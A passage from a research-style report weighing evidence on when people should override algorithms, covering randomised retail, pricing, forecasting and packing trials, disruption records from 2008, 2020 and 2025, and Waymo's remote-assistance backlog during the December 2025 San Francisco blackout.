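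Margin is a more promising explanation. The first trial concerned products that the algorithm had flagged for poor performance, so many of them probably resembled the lower half of the second trial's ranking, where merchants' changes did not help or did harm. Kesavan and colleagues think merchants are more motivated to get high-margin products right. Consistent with this, merchants changed forecasts for established products by an average of 17 per cent when margins were high and 13 per cent when they were low.

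Supplier size probably matters less. Merchants helped more with products from large suppliers, who may have more to tell them, but this gain was also limited to high-margin products.

It may also matter that merchants in the second trial were changing an input. In the first trial, an override settled whether a store kept a product, so every mistake took effect in full. In the second, the algorithm still had to turn the changed forecast into a stocking decision, and a small forecast error may not alter that decision. Neither trial tested this directly, because neither randomly assigned some merchants to change inputs and others to change decisions. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, which combines a laboratory experiment with a field study, comes closer. It reports that forecasts were more accurate when an algorithm learned how much weight to give human judgement than when people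 adjusted the algorithm's output. Learning the weight also beat simply feeding human judgement into the model, so moving people from the output to the input is not enough by itself.

The choice of products seems to explain more of the disagreement than the form of the override does, though two trials can't settle it.

### Discounts at Zalando

Zalando, an online fashion retailer with more than 50 million customers, sets most of its prices by algorithm. Each week the system forecasts demand for every product in each country at 15 possible discounts, then chooses discounts that should maximise profit. Category managers, who each follow a small part of the fashion market, can then cut a price further, but they have to choose one discount for all countries, while the algorithm can vary it by country.

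*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two trials that blocked some of the managers' discounts at random. To limit the risk to the business, the first trial considered only the half of the discounts that looked worst, based on the predicted difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's. It covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. The second trial covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and blocked discounts regardless of their predicted quality. The managers did not know about the experiment, at least in the first trial.

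| Effect of blocking managers' discounts | First trial: weaker half of discounts | Second trial: all discounts |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No clear effect |

The figures for the second trial are for products that managers had tried to discount. The 237 per cent is probably so large because the discounted products were earning close to nothing, so even a small gain was a large percentage increase.

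Huelden and colleagues also divided the managers' discounts in the second trial into two halves by predicted quality. Blocking the better half reduced profit. Blocking the weaker half seemed to raise it, but the estimate was too imprecise to be sure. Zalando could therefore use a simple calculation to screen its managers' discounts and accept only those that pass. This would probably earn more than letting either the managers or the algorithm decide everything.

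It is less clear what the managers who set good discounts knew. They follow fashion trends that may not have shown up in sales data yet, which would count as private knowledge. But Huelden and colleagues also point out that Zalando limits how far its algorithm may change a price from one week to the next, and managers can exceed that limit. If the algorithm's forecast supports a deep discount that the rules forbid, the manager contributes a second opinion and the authority to go ahead, and the company could get part of the same benefit by relaxing the rule. The managers' advantage would then come partly from having more freedom to act, like the shop manager who can phone another supplier when the ordering program cannot.

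Both trials were also too short to show what happens to unsold coats in spring. A manager who discounts early gives up margin now but may avoid a deeper discount later, so measuring only two weeks of profit could make some overrides look worse than they were. The algorithms are also changing, and overrides that improved on the old prices may not improve on those set by newer algorithms. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) reports that a new Zalando algorithm for sales events raised profit by 6 per cent, based on 23 tests in 12 countries.

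### A trial in which people did worse with new products

The best evidence against the car-parts result comes from a large consumer-goods company that supplies one of China's biggest online retailers. In *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 1,888 of the company's stock items to three ways of forecasting demand. A machine-learning system worked alone on the first group. Human forecasters could step in at two of the six forecasting stages for the second group, and took part in all six for the third. The forecasters were 15 specialists, each with more than four years' experience. The table gives the average error as a percentage of actual demand.

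| Product and forecast | System alone | People at two stages | People at all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, two weeks ahead | 81 | 100 | 199 |
| New, 13 weeks ahead | 105 | 92 | 223 |
| Established, two weeks ahead | 50 | 31 | 55 |
| Established, 13 weeks ahead | 159 | 135 | 78 |

Full human involvement roughly doubled the error for new products (those launched within the past six months), but it halved the error of the long-range forecast for established products. Nearly the reverse happened with car parts, where merchants helped with new products and did harm with most old ones.

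One likely reason is that the forecasters had less information that was missing from their system. The retailer was already sending it demand signals and the company was entering scheduled promotions, so the data already included much of what a well-connected merchant might learn from a phone call. If the forecasters had no separate source on new products, they could only look for patterns in a few weeks of noisy sales, which people are bad at. For established products, they could draw on years of experience with how demand develops over a season.

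The outcomes also differ, since Revilla and colleagues measured forecast error, and Kesavan and colleagues stress that a more accurate forecast need not bring more profit. The group with full human involvement had only 269 items because the researchers capped it to limit the forecasters' workload. The trial ran for 50 weeks, but the researchers analysed only the last one, which fell in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Without results from a normal week, nobody can tell how much of the pattern is due to the products and how much to conditions that spring.

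The trial rules out a simple policy of putting people in charge of whatever is new. The car-parts merchants did well because they could call someone who had seen the sales, an advantage that forecasters without such contacts lack.

### Warehouse workers who choose a bigger box

Workers override algorithms too. In Alibaba's warehouses in China, an algorithm tells packers which box to use for each order and how to arrange the items. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, typically by taking a larger box. These changes increased packing time and, on average, made the work less efficient.

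Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons why packers deviate from the algorithm's instructions. In an *information deviation*, the packer knows something the algorithm doesn't, such as that a pair of boots won't bend to fit the box. In a *complexity deviation*, the instructions might work but are too fiddly to follow, or the packer would rather not try. Packers making the first kind use knowledge the algorithm lacks, as the car-parts merchants did with new products. The second kind adds no knowledge about the package, but the company can learn something from it about how people work.

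The researchers trained a program to predict which packages the packers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance instead of having the company order its packers to obey. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. For the targeted packages, the new algorithm cut the rate of switching to larger boxes from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent and average packing time by 4.5 per cent.

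The trial is only indirect evidence on P4 because it didn't compare packers who could override with packers who couldn't. It does show that a company can learn from overrides. If packers keep rejecting the same kind of box, engineers can fix the instructions once instead of leaving packers to correct them thousands of times a day. Packers still put the targeted packages into larger boxes nearly a quarter of the time, so the program captured only part of what they knew or preferred.

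### Managers who knew their staff

Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied a trial in which an algorithm entirely replaced managers in assigning work to some staff, a task that most companies also face. In the second half of 2023, the government agency that enforces Peru's environmental rules randomly divided its legal analysts into two groups. Managers assigned cases to one group, and an algorithm assigned them to the other. The study followed 1,405 cases and 95 analysts.

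Analysts finished about 40 per cent of cases on time under the managers, and about 5 percentage points fewer with the algorithm's lists. The gap grew as the backlog built up. Fines and appeals were much the same in both groups, so the faster work under the managers was not more careless.

The managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts. The algorithm had data on how complex each case was and how soon it would expire, but not on which analysts wrote well or stayed reliable under pressure. The agency was hiring dozens of temporary staff to clear its backlog, and when it ran the algorithm in June, 34 of the 104 analysts on its list had not yet been hired. The algorithm had to treat them as interchangeable, although a manager could learn how they differed within weeks of working with them.

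The algorithm also evened out workloads, so the trial tested two changes at once, and some of the loss may have come from the change in workloads. Ferreira and Cermeño León did find that the program could help without sacrificing managers' judgement. Suggested completion dates raised on-time completion by about 4 points, mostly for cases that managers had assigned.

### Why a supervisor may never learn who was right

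Managers in these trials kept overriding good decisions for months or years. Stubbornness is one possible reason. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) gives another that applies even to someone who updates her beliefs sensibly.

De Véricourt and Gurkan give the example of a doctor who has a machine's advice on whether to perform a biopsy. Performing the biopsy shows her whether the machine was right, but if she overrules its recommendation to do one, she usually never finds out. They call this a *verification bias*. Because each case matters so much, she focuses on the best choice for that patient and doesn't perform extra biopsies just to test the machine.

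A shop buyer can get stuck in the same way. Suppose a program recommends new products, and she initially thinks it is equally likely to be good, with 80 per cent of its recommendations selling well, or poor, with 60 per cent. If she stocks a recommended product and it sells well, the odds that the program is good rise by a factor of 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. If it doesn't, the odds halve (0.2/0.4). If she refuses to stock it, the odds don't change, because she doesn't find out whether it would have sold well.

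If the first product fails, the odds that the program is good rather than poor drop to one to two. If she then decides to reject every recommendation until the odds are even again, they will stay at one to two, because only products she stocks can change them.

De Véricourt and Gurkan analyse a richer model in which the supervisor also has her own view of each case. They update her belief with Bayes' rule, as this example does. They find that under some conditions she hesitates for ever, regularly overruling the machine but never ignoring it completely. Under some conditions she may also become wrongly convinced that the machine is better. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both work, explains that constant overriding is therefore not proof of algorithm aversion.

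This is a theoretical result, and it depends on outcomes staying hidden after one of the two choices. The car-parts merchants could see whether the products they kept were selling, but not what the same store would have earned without them. Random assignment made it possible to estimate that difference, and a company could keep estimating it by always following the algorithm in a small random share of its stores. It would lose a little profit in those stores if the merchants' decisions were better, but it would find out if they stopped being better.

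### Private knowledge that justifies an override

The successful overrides mostly relied on facts that people knew but the system did not have. A supplier knew how a new part was selling, a manager knew which analyst could handle a hard case, and a packer could see the shape of the item in her hands. Facts like these can make a system error likely enough to justify an override. General experience is weaker evidence because a system with a long sales history has already captured much of it, though it sometimes helps, as it did with the long-range forecasts in China.

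Another good reason to override a system is knowing that its data are wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a hotline for reports of child maltreatment, where staff saw a computer's risk score before deciding whether to investigate. When the score was incorrect, staff were less likely to follow the recommendation, even if departing from it required a supervisor's approval. The errors were not part of a randomised trial, but this is some of the most direct evidence that people can notice a faulty output without an alarm.

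The size and direction of an adjustment also give some indication of the knowledge behind it. *Forecast value added in demand planning*, by Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, covers about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Human adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward ones usually improved it, particularly when large. A forecaster presumably has a reason to halve a forecast, such as a lost customer, but may add 5 per cent only out of optimism.

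Managers can make worse decisions when they act on private knowledge that doesn't help them predict sales. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a non-randomized study of a car-parts retailer that supplies both its own stores and independent ones. Managers' overrides helped with new parts and parts with volatile demand. But managers also knew that independent owners wanted to spend less on stock, and they tended to oblige them. At independent stores, 37 per cent of overrides reduced what the store stocked, compared with 7 per cent at the company's own stores, and the independent stores often went without parts that would probably have sold.

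People also differ greatly in how well they use the freedom to override an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions in the United States by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. By contrast, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested AI investment advice with and without a human banker at a European savings bank. The bankers had the final say, and the paper reports results that run against the concern that they would override the system inefficiently. A company that allows overrides therefore needs to know whose overrides help and for which products.

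### New products are only partly like disruptions

Almost all of these trials took place under ordinary trading conditions. They are good evidence about new products, one item on Sheffi's list, but much weaker evidence about disruptions. New products and disruptions both leave a system without useful history, but when a retailer starts selling a new car part, the rest of the market carries on as before and the manufacturer already has sales figures. In the first week of a flood or a pandemic, the manufacturer may know as little as the merchant. People may also trust the algorithm less in a crisis, whether or not that is justified.

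Peru's hiring surge was an abrupt change, and the managers did better there, but the agency had planned the surge and the managers met the new staff every day. The final week of Revilla and colleagues' study fell during a real disruption. The results for that week favor people on long-range forecasts for familiar products but count against them on new products, which is not the pattern we would expect from Sheffi's argument.

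A disruption would also increase the number of decisions merchants have to make. The 24 merchants in the spare-parts trial handled about 730 products each on average. This was manageable in a normal year because nearly all the benefit came from the top fifth, or about 150 products per merchant. A disruption could make hundreds of forecasts wrong in the same week, including those for products that had never needed attention, and a merchant has time to phone only a limited number of suppliers each day.

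## Records from disruptions: algorithms and people in recession and pandemic

Companies rarely run experiments during a crisis, so the evidence from real disruptions comes mostly from records they keep anyway, such as sales, orders and alerts. These records cover conditions that the randomised trials of overrides mostly missed. However, they don't show what would have happened if people had left a system alone, so researchers have to estimate that or do without it.

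### Supermarket forecasts in 2008 and 2020

Shaw's Supermarkets expected to get through the 2008 recession fairly well because people have to eat. Sheffi reports that the chain still sold about as many items as before, but shoppers switched from expensive products to store brands, pasta and soup. Its forecasting program relied on pre-recession data, so staff had to adjust the forecasts by hand. An alarm that tracked only total unit sales would not have detected the change in what shoppers bought.

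Larry Lapide, then director of demand management at Sheffi's MIT centre, explained the problem in SupplyChainBrain's *Forecasting on the Down Side* (2009). Demand varies with promotions, the economy, the seasons, long-term trends and causes nobody can identify. In a recession, promotions and the economy matter more, while seasons and trends matter less. A program fitted to years of growth therefore gives too much weight to seasons and trends.

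Sheffi gives no figures on whether the adjusted forecasts were more accurate. Staff could probably guess that pasta sales would rise, but they may have raised the forecasts too far. The case supports P2, the premise that the world changes enough to make a system's outputs worse, but it doesn't test P4, the premise that a person would do better.

The grocery delivery company Instacart measured how badly the 2020 pandemic affected its program for predicting whether a shop will have an item in stock. The program learns from delivery workers' reports of what they found on the shelves. In mid-March its accuracy fell from 93 to 61 per cent, according to *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020). Engineers then trained it on at most ten days of data instead of several weeks, adjusted its settings and updated its predictions hourly instead of every three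 hours. By June its accuracy was about 85 per cent, a recovery of three-quarters of the loss.

People were essential to the recovery. The engineers changed how the program learned but left the individual predictions to it. It covered hundreds of millions of items, far too many for people to judge by hand every hour. The accuracy measure had also alerted the engineers to the problem, which counts against the part of P3 about a system not detecting its own failure in time.

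The brewer AB InBev had a similar experience with its sales forecasts. Purdue University describes a method that recalibrates forecasts as new sales data arrive. It cut forecast error by over 30 per cent compared with other methods, including the company's previous one. These comparisons were between algorithms, so they show that a better program could recover some of the lost accuracy, but not how accurately a sales manager would have forecast.

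Fresh data can still be misleading. In *Back-to-Back Storms Are Exposing Grocery Forecasting Weakness*, a trade commentary on the January 2026 snow and ice storms in the United States, Madison (2026) points out that online grocers often substitute or cancel out-of-stock items. Their records can then show falling demand when customers wanted more. Madison says Walmart has moved towards shorter forecasting horizons and gives recent data more weight during disruptions, but offers no measurements of how well this works.

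### How a grocer sets its safety stock

The most detailed comparison of people and algorithms in a disruption comes from one distribution centre of a European online grocer. In *Algorithm aversion during disruptions*, Wang, Sanchez Rodrigues and colleagues (2024) studied the centre's *safety stock*, the extra stock a company holds in case demand exceeds the forecast.

The grocer uses an *order-up-to rule*. Each day, the system works out how much stock it needs to cover demand until a new order can arrive, and orders the difference between that and what it already has:

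order = forecast demand until delivery + safety stock − stock on hand or on the way

Suppose delivery takes three days and the system forecasts sales of 100 units a day, or 300 in total. The standard deviation of its past three-day forecast errors is 30 units. If the errors are normally distributed, it needs a safety stock of 1.645 × 30, or about 49 units, to have enough stock 95 per cent of the time. It aims for 349 units, so if it has 250 on hand or on the way, it orders 99.

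In a disruption, the forecasts may become less accurate even if average demand stays the same, so the grocer needs more safety stock. The difficulty is to know how much more. Wang and colleagues compared three ways to estimate the size of future errors:

- The *historical rule* gives equal weight to the errors of the past 30 days. They believe this is the rule the grocer was already using.
- *Exponential smoothing* combines the previous estimate with the latest error, so recent errors count most.
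- *GARCH*, a method common in finance, also updates its estimate after each error, but fits the weights to the data and includes a baseline level of volatility.

The difference matters most just after conditions change. If typical errors jump from 30 units to 90, the ideal safety stock rises from 49 to 148. After three days of such errors, the historical rule still estimates the typical error at only about 40 units, because 27 of its 30 days came before the jump, and it sets a safety stock of 66. Exponential smoothing that gives half the weight to the latest squared error estimates the typical error at about 85 units and sets a safety stock of 140.

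### Replaying 2020 without the managers

The grocer's purchasing managers could change the system's recommendations. They found it hard to alter the demand forecasts, which came from a separate system, and auditors relied on the stock records. Safety stock was easier to change, so a manager who wanted a bigger order could raise that instead.

Wang and colleagues had daily records for 17 kinds of fruit and vegetables from October 2018 to September 2019, and for 28 products from 2020, including meat, drinks and toiletries. They simulated each period with the original sales and demand forecasts, but each algorithm set the safety stock and managers could not change it. If a supplier had delivered only 70 per cent of a real order, the simulation also delivered 70 per cent of the algorithm's order. Fresh food that stayed too long in the simulated warehouse counted as waste.

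They then compared each algorithm's results with those of the managers' actual orders. The table gives the differences for 2020. Availability is the share of days on which a product was still in stock after the day's sales.

| Compared with managers' orders in 2020 | Historical rule | Exponential smoothing | GARCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | +8.9 points | +13.6 points | +13.6 points |
| Average stock, in days of sales | −2.3 | −1.0 (unclear) | −0.5 (unclear) |
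| Daily waste, in days of sales | −0.017 | −0.006 (unclear) | −0.004 (unclear) |

"Unclear" means that the difference could easily be due to chance. The availability result is the firmest because, in 2020, a joint test of all four sets of orders found a significant difference only in availability. The reported percentage gains imply that products were in stock on about 84 per cent of days with the managers' orders, 93 per cent with the historical rule and 98 per cent with exponential smoothing.

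The managers had ordered more than the historical rule recommended, yet their products ran out more often. Some of the extra stock may have been the wrong products or arrived at the wrong time. Exponential smoothing and GARCH gave higher availability than the historical rule, but were not clearly better on stock or waste. Wang and colleagues recommend exponential smoothing because it did as well as GARCH and is much simpler.

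The algorithms had a smaller advantage before the pandemic. A joint test found no significant difference in availability, though exponential smoothing would have reduced average stock by about half a day's sales. The managers' changes therefore seem to have done the most harm during the disruption, when, by Sheffi's argument, they should have helped most.

The results support P2 but count against P4. In 2020, availability was clearly lower under the historical rule than under exponential smoothing, by 4.7 points, whereas before the pandemic the gap was small and uncertain. The rule had therefore become less suited to the task, but the managers' orders were even worse.

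### Why managers may have changed more

Wang and colleagues suggest that managers lost faith in the algorithm when conditions changed, whether or not it was still working well. They also suggest that absent colleagues and urgent problems left managers with less time to learn how the algorithm worked, and developers with less time to explain or improve it. Finally, they suggest that people find it harder to judge a change in how much demand varies than a change in its average level, and safety stock depends on the variation.

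These explanations are plausible, but the study supports them mostly with theory and earlier experiments, and offers little direct evidence from interviews with the managers. If the explanation about time is correct, it is also relevant to P5, the premise that enough people can take over in time.

### How far to trust the safety-stock result

The evidence that managers intervened more in 2020 is indirect. Wang and colleagues had no log of the managers' changes, so they inferred them from the gap between actual orders and the historical rule's recommendations, which was much larger in 2020. They took the close match between the two before the pandemic as evidence that the grocer used this rule. If the grocer had changed its algorithm in 2020, the gap would have grown without any change in the managers' behaviour. The two periods also covered different products.

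A more serious problem is that the simulation treats recorded sales as demand, although sales understate demand when a product runs out. If the managers had 70 cartons of eggs and sold them all, an algorithm with 80 appears to have had enough, even if customers wanted 100. This happens on the days when the managers had too little stock, so it makes the algorithms look better than they were. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but do not estimate its effect on their comparison.

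The understated demand probably doesn't explain the whole result, because exponential smoothing and GARCH beat the historical rule on the same data. But the gap between the managers and the algorithms could be much smaller than 9 to 14 points. The study covers only one distribution centre and 28 products in 2020, so it is good evidence that managers can make things worse in a disruption, but it doesn't show how often they do.

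### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

The patients that hospital software monitored changed abruptly in 2020. Epic Systems, a maker of medical records software, sells a program that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the program's alerts before and after each hospital group's first COVID-19 case, including at most one alert per patient per day.

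| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The share rose partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations, which left them with fewer and sicker patients. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953, the share would still have risen to about 14 per cent. But the number of alerts also rose by 43 per cent, and two weeks later it was more than 1,500 a day.

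The University of Michigan's hospital paused its automated sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, say the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which led to spurious alerts. A fever that would once have pointed to a bacterial infection might now come from COVID-19. The hospital's committee for overseeing clinical AI, which one of the paper's co-authors chairs, decided to switch the program off.

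People noticed a problem that the program had not flagged, and the hospital acted within weeks. This is one of the better examples of the early part of Sheffi's argument. But Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were accurate, and some of the extra alerts may have been for patients who really were very ill. They cite evidence that more than a quarter of hospital patients in the first COVID-19 wave needed intensive care or died. They also note that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time, so switching the program off might have been sensible even if it was still detecting sepsis.

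The program may have been a poor fit even before the pandemic. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) cites an outside evaluation in which the program missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis. It scored 0.63 for telling patients with sepsis from those without, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect program 1. The case for switching off a program this weak depends less on the disruption.

Nurses and doctors were already treating these patients, so switching off the alerts removed a source of advice but didn't require them to take over a task from the software. Neither account of the shutdown reports whether staff detected sepsis sooner or later without the alerts, so the episode doesn't test P4.

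### Banks kept their models

In August 2020 the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning for tasks such as detecting money laundering. *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (Bank of England, 2021) reports that the 26 banks that took part held about 88 per cent of the assets of all UK banks. Roughly nine of these banks (about 35 per cent) said the pandemic had made their models perform worse.

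Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, attribute this to sharp changes in the economy, such as rising unemployment and the number of borrowers whom banks allowed to postpone mortgage payments. Both traditional and newer models needed recalibrating. Yet half the banks said machine learning had become more important to their future operations, and none said it had become less important.

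One reason is that the pandemic created more work. Banks received far more customer enquiries and had to process large numbers of applications for government-backed loans, and some used machine learning to do so. Some also reported difficulty hiring or keeping skilled staff. A company may therefore have too few people to do the work, and need automation most, during the same disruption that makes its models less accurate.

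The survey collected banks' own assessments and did not measure how much accuracy the models had lost. It is reasonable evidence that P2 held at a substantial minority of banks, but it doesn't compare the models with human judgement. The Bank of England recommended monitoring models continuously instead of relying on one-off tests.

### Gold, tariffs and economic forecasts in 2025

A more recent disruption allows a rare comparison between models and human forecasters. GDPNow, a program run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, estimates US economic growth in the current quarter from data as they come out. In February 2025, its estimate for the first quarter fell from 2.3 to −1.5 per cent within a week (Pendered, 2025, *GDPNow*).

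Much of the fall came from gold. Traders expected new tariffs, so they moved gold bars from foreign vaults to American ones. Gold imports rose from about $13 billion in December to about $33 billion in January. The program subtracts imports when it calculates growth, and it counted the gold as goods that people would use, although most of it was only moving between vaults.

Patrick Higgins, the economist who developed GDPNow, suspected the cause before the official figures on gold came out. He had good reason to, because Swiss gold exports to the United States had risen from under $400 million a month in early 2024 to $17.2 billion in January 2025 (Atlanta Fed, 2025). By 6 March, Higgins had produced a second version of GDPNow that left gold out. He had changed the program in the middle of a quarter only once before, during the pandemic in 2020.

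The table compares the forecasts with the first official estimate, which was −0.3 per cent at an annual rate. The Blue Chip survey collects professional economists' forecasts.

| Forecast for the first quarter of 2025 | Growth | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original GDPNow, final | −2.7% | −2.4 |
| GDPNow without gold, final | −1.5% | −1.2 |
| Blue Chip average, April | Between 0 and 1% | +0.3 to +1.3 |
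| New York Fed's model, mid-April | About 2.6% | About +2.9 |

The figure for the New York Fed's model comes from Economist Writing Every Day's *GDPNow* (2025). Higgins's change halved GDPNow's final error, and the professional economists were closer than either the original GDPNow or the New York model. This is good evidence that people can help when they know what an unusual figure means, although leaving out gold was an override rather than a takeover.

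Even the remaining error was partly due to a human decision. Higgins (2025), in *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter*, explains that government statisticians had adjusted their figures for business inventories to account for the surge in imports. By one estimate, this adjustment raised official growth by 1.2 percentage points. The monthly data GDPNow used did not include the adjustment, so its forecast could not reflect it.

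Over a longer period the economists don't do as well. Before the pandemic, their forecasts two and a half months ahead were moderately more accurate than GDPNow's. From 2021 to early 2025 they were slightly less accurate on overall growth. GDPNow had also become less accurate, so the economists' forecasts must have worsened more.

This comparison covers only 17 quarters, and for early 2025 it uses the version of GDPNow without gold, so the program gets credit for Higgins's work. GDPNow also benefited from luck, because its errors on different parts of the economy tended to cancel out. The economists were slightly better at forecasting those parts separately. They use models too, so this isn't a clean comparison of people and machines. But it does show why P2 cannot establish P4. A disruption can make both a program's data and an expert's experience poor guides to the present.

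## Robots in service: driverless taxis, warehouses and disaster sites

A planner can correct a bad sales forecast the next morning, but a driverless taxi that stops at a junction needs attention within minutes because traffic builds up behind it. Robots in daily service therefore give better evidence than sales records on P5, the premise that enough people can step in in time. Much of that evidence comes from Waymo, the leading driverless taxi company in the United States, and from one night in San Francisco.

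### The San Francisco blackout, step by step

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gives the company's account of what went wrong:

1. Traffic signals went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns.
2. A car sometimes also sent a request to a remote assistant, to confirm that it had chosen the safest action.
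3. Because so many signals were out, a large number of cars sent requests at about the same time, and a backlog formed.
4. Cars waited for answers and added to the congestion on streets that were already jammed.

Waymo then suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

By Waymo's count, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that the fleet stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally. According to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), at least three cars got in the way of emergency services,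 delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

Waymo's figure and the city's are compatible. The cars crossed more than four dark signals for every long stop, so the driving software could often handle a dark signal. The procedure for checking with a person failed. Waymo says it introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The company had, in effect, designed its help system for a small fleet and a local power cut, but by December its fleet was larger and the outage more widespread. However, an assistant may have confirmed some of the 7,000 crossings, so they don't show how well the cars would have done without help.

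### Counting stops, cars and assistants

The Assembly's paper and Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, count more than 1,500 stops, and one car can stop at several junctions in an evening. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA treat the stops as separate vehicles. Fifteen hundred cars would have been about half of Waymo's fleet, which was spread over six cities. The number of cars that stopped is unclear. In January the company declined to give it to state regulators in public, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*.

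Most of the stops ended without anyone going out to the car. Waymo told KQED that it knew of 62 retrievals by its own roadside staff or tow trucks, and of two cars that first responders had to move. SFCTA puts the retrievals at 63 or more. If each retrieval ended one long stop, a person at the scene took over and drove or towed the car away in about 4 per cent of the long stops. In the rest, either an assistant eventually answered or the car started moving again by itself.

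Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts about 70 remote assistants on duty around the world at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) also gives the figure of 70. KQED misreads it as the number of assistants Waymo "employs", but keeping 70 posts filled day and night takes roughly 300 people working 40 hours a week. The figure of 70 dates from February 2026, so the number on duty during the blackout may have been different.

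### How a fleet runs out of helpers

With 70 assistants for 3,000 cars, each assistant covers about 43. That can work very well on an ordinary day, because the cars need help at different times. A calculation with invented rates shows how quickly it can fail.

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road and 70 assistants, and each request takes an assistant one minute. On an ordinary day, a car sends one request per hour of driving. Including the minute of help, that is one request every 61 minutes, so the fleet sends about 16 requests a minute and keeps about 16 assistants busy. As long as the requests are unrelated, more than 30 assistants will hardly ever be busy at once.

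Now suppose the lights go out and each car requests help after every five minutes of driving. Help takes one minute, so if it always started immediately, each car would send a request every six minutes and the fleet of 1,000 would send about 167 a minute. The assistants can answer only 70 a minute, so each car gets help once every 1,000/70 minutes, or about 14.3. It spends five of those minutes driving, one getting help and more than eight waiting.

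In general, if there are N cars and c assistants, each request takes S minutes, and a car drives for D minutes between requests, then once all the assistants are busy

average wait = N × S / c − D − S

| Driving between requests | Assistants needed | Average wait | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 16 | Almost none | 16 |
| 20 minutes | 48 | Almost none | 48 |
| 10 minutes | 91 | 3.3 minutes | 300 |
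| 5 minutes | 167 | 8.3 minutes | 650 |

The company notices very little until cars need help about once every 13 minutes. Beyond that point, a modest rise in requests leaves hundreds of cars stopped in the road. In an ordinary month three-quarters of the assistants are idle, so a manager looking at that month might well conclude that the company has too many.

By the same formula, cars would still wait about 1.1 minutes if the company doubled its staff to 140 during the blackout. If it instead cut requests by two-thirds, to one per car every 15 minutes of driving, 63 assistants would be enough to avoid a lasting queue. Better software can therefore shorten waits more than a large reserve of people can, provided that the software can safely do without the assistants' answers.

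The queue in a real fleet could be shorter or longer than in this sketch. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, which his office released with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), Waymo said that an exchange with an assistant typically lasts only seconds and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant replies. Both would shorten the queue. But the assistants also serve Waymo's other cities, and stopped cars create new problems for the cars behind them.

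Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis pictured that night were blocking other robotaxis. He suspects that the industry is bad at sorting and assigning requests once there are more than its staff can handle. Suppose car B is stuck behind car A, and B's request came in first. An assistant who answers requests in order will waste time on B, which can't move until A does. Smith was speculating before Waymo had published its explanation, but the backlog Waymo described is consistent with his suspicion.

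Nobody outside the companies can put real numbers into the formula. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that all seven companies the senator wrote to, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often people help their cars. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive. That may be true, but the number would be very useful for estimating how many people the company needs when something goes wrong.

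Remote staff at most of these companies also cannot take over the driving. Waymo's assistants give advice, which the car can reject. The company has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Tesla told the senator that its remote operators can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour. When a Waymo car won't move, somebody has to get to it through the same traffic before they can take over.

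### What counts as a safe stop

Engineers sort automated driving into levels under the SAE J3016 standard. At level 3, the system drives but relies on a person to take over when alerted. At level 4, the system must operate without that person. If it can't continue driving, it must reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that keeps the risk of a crash low.

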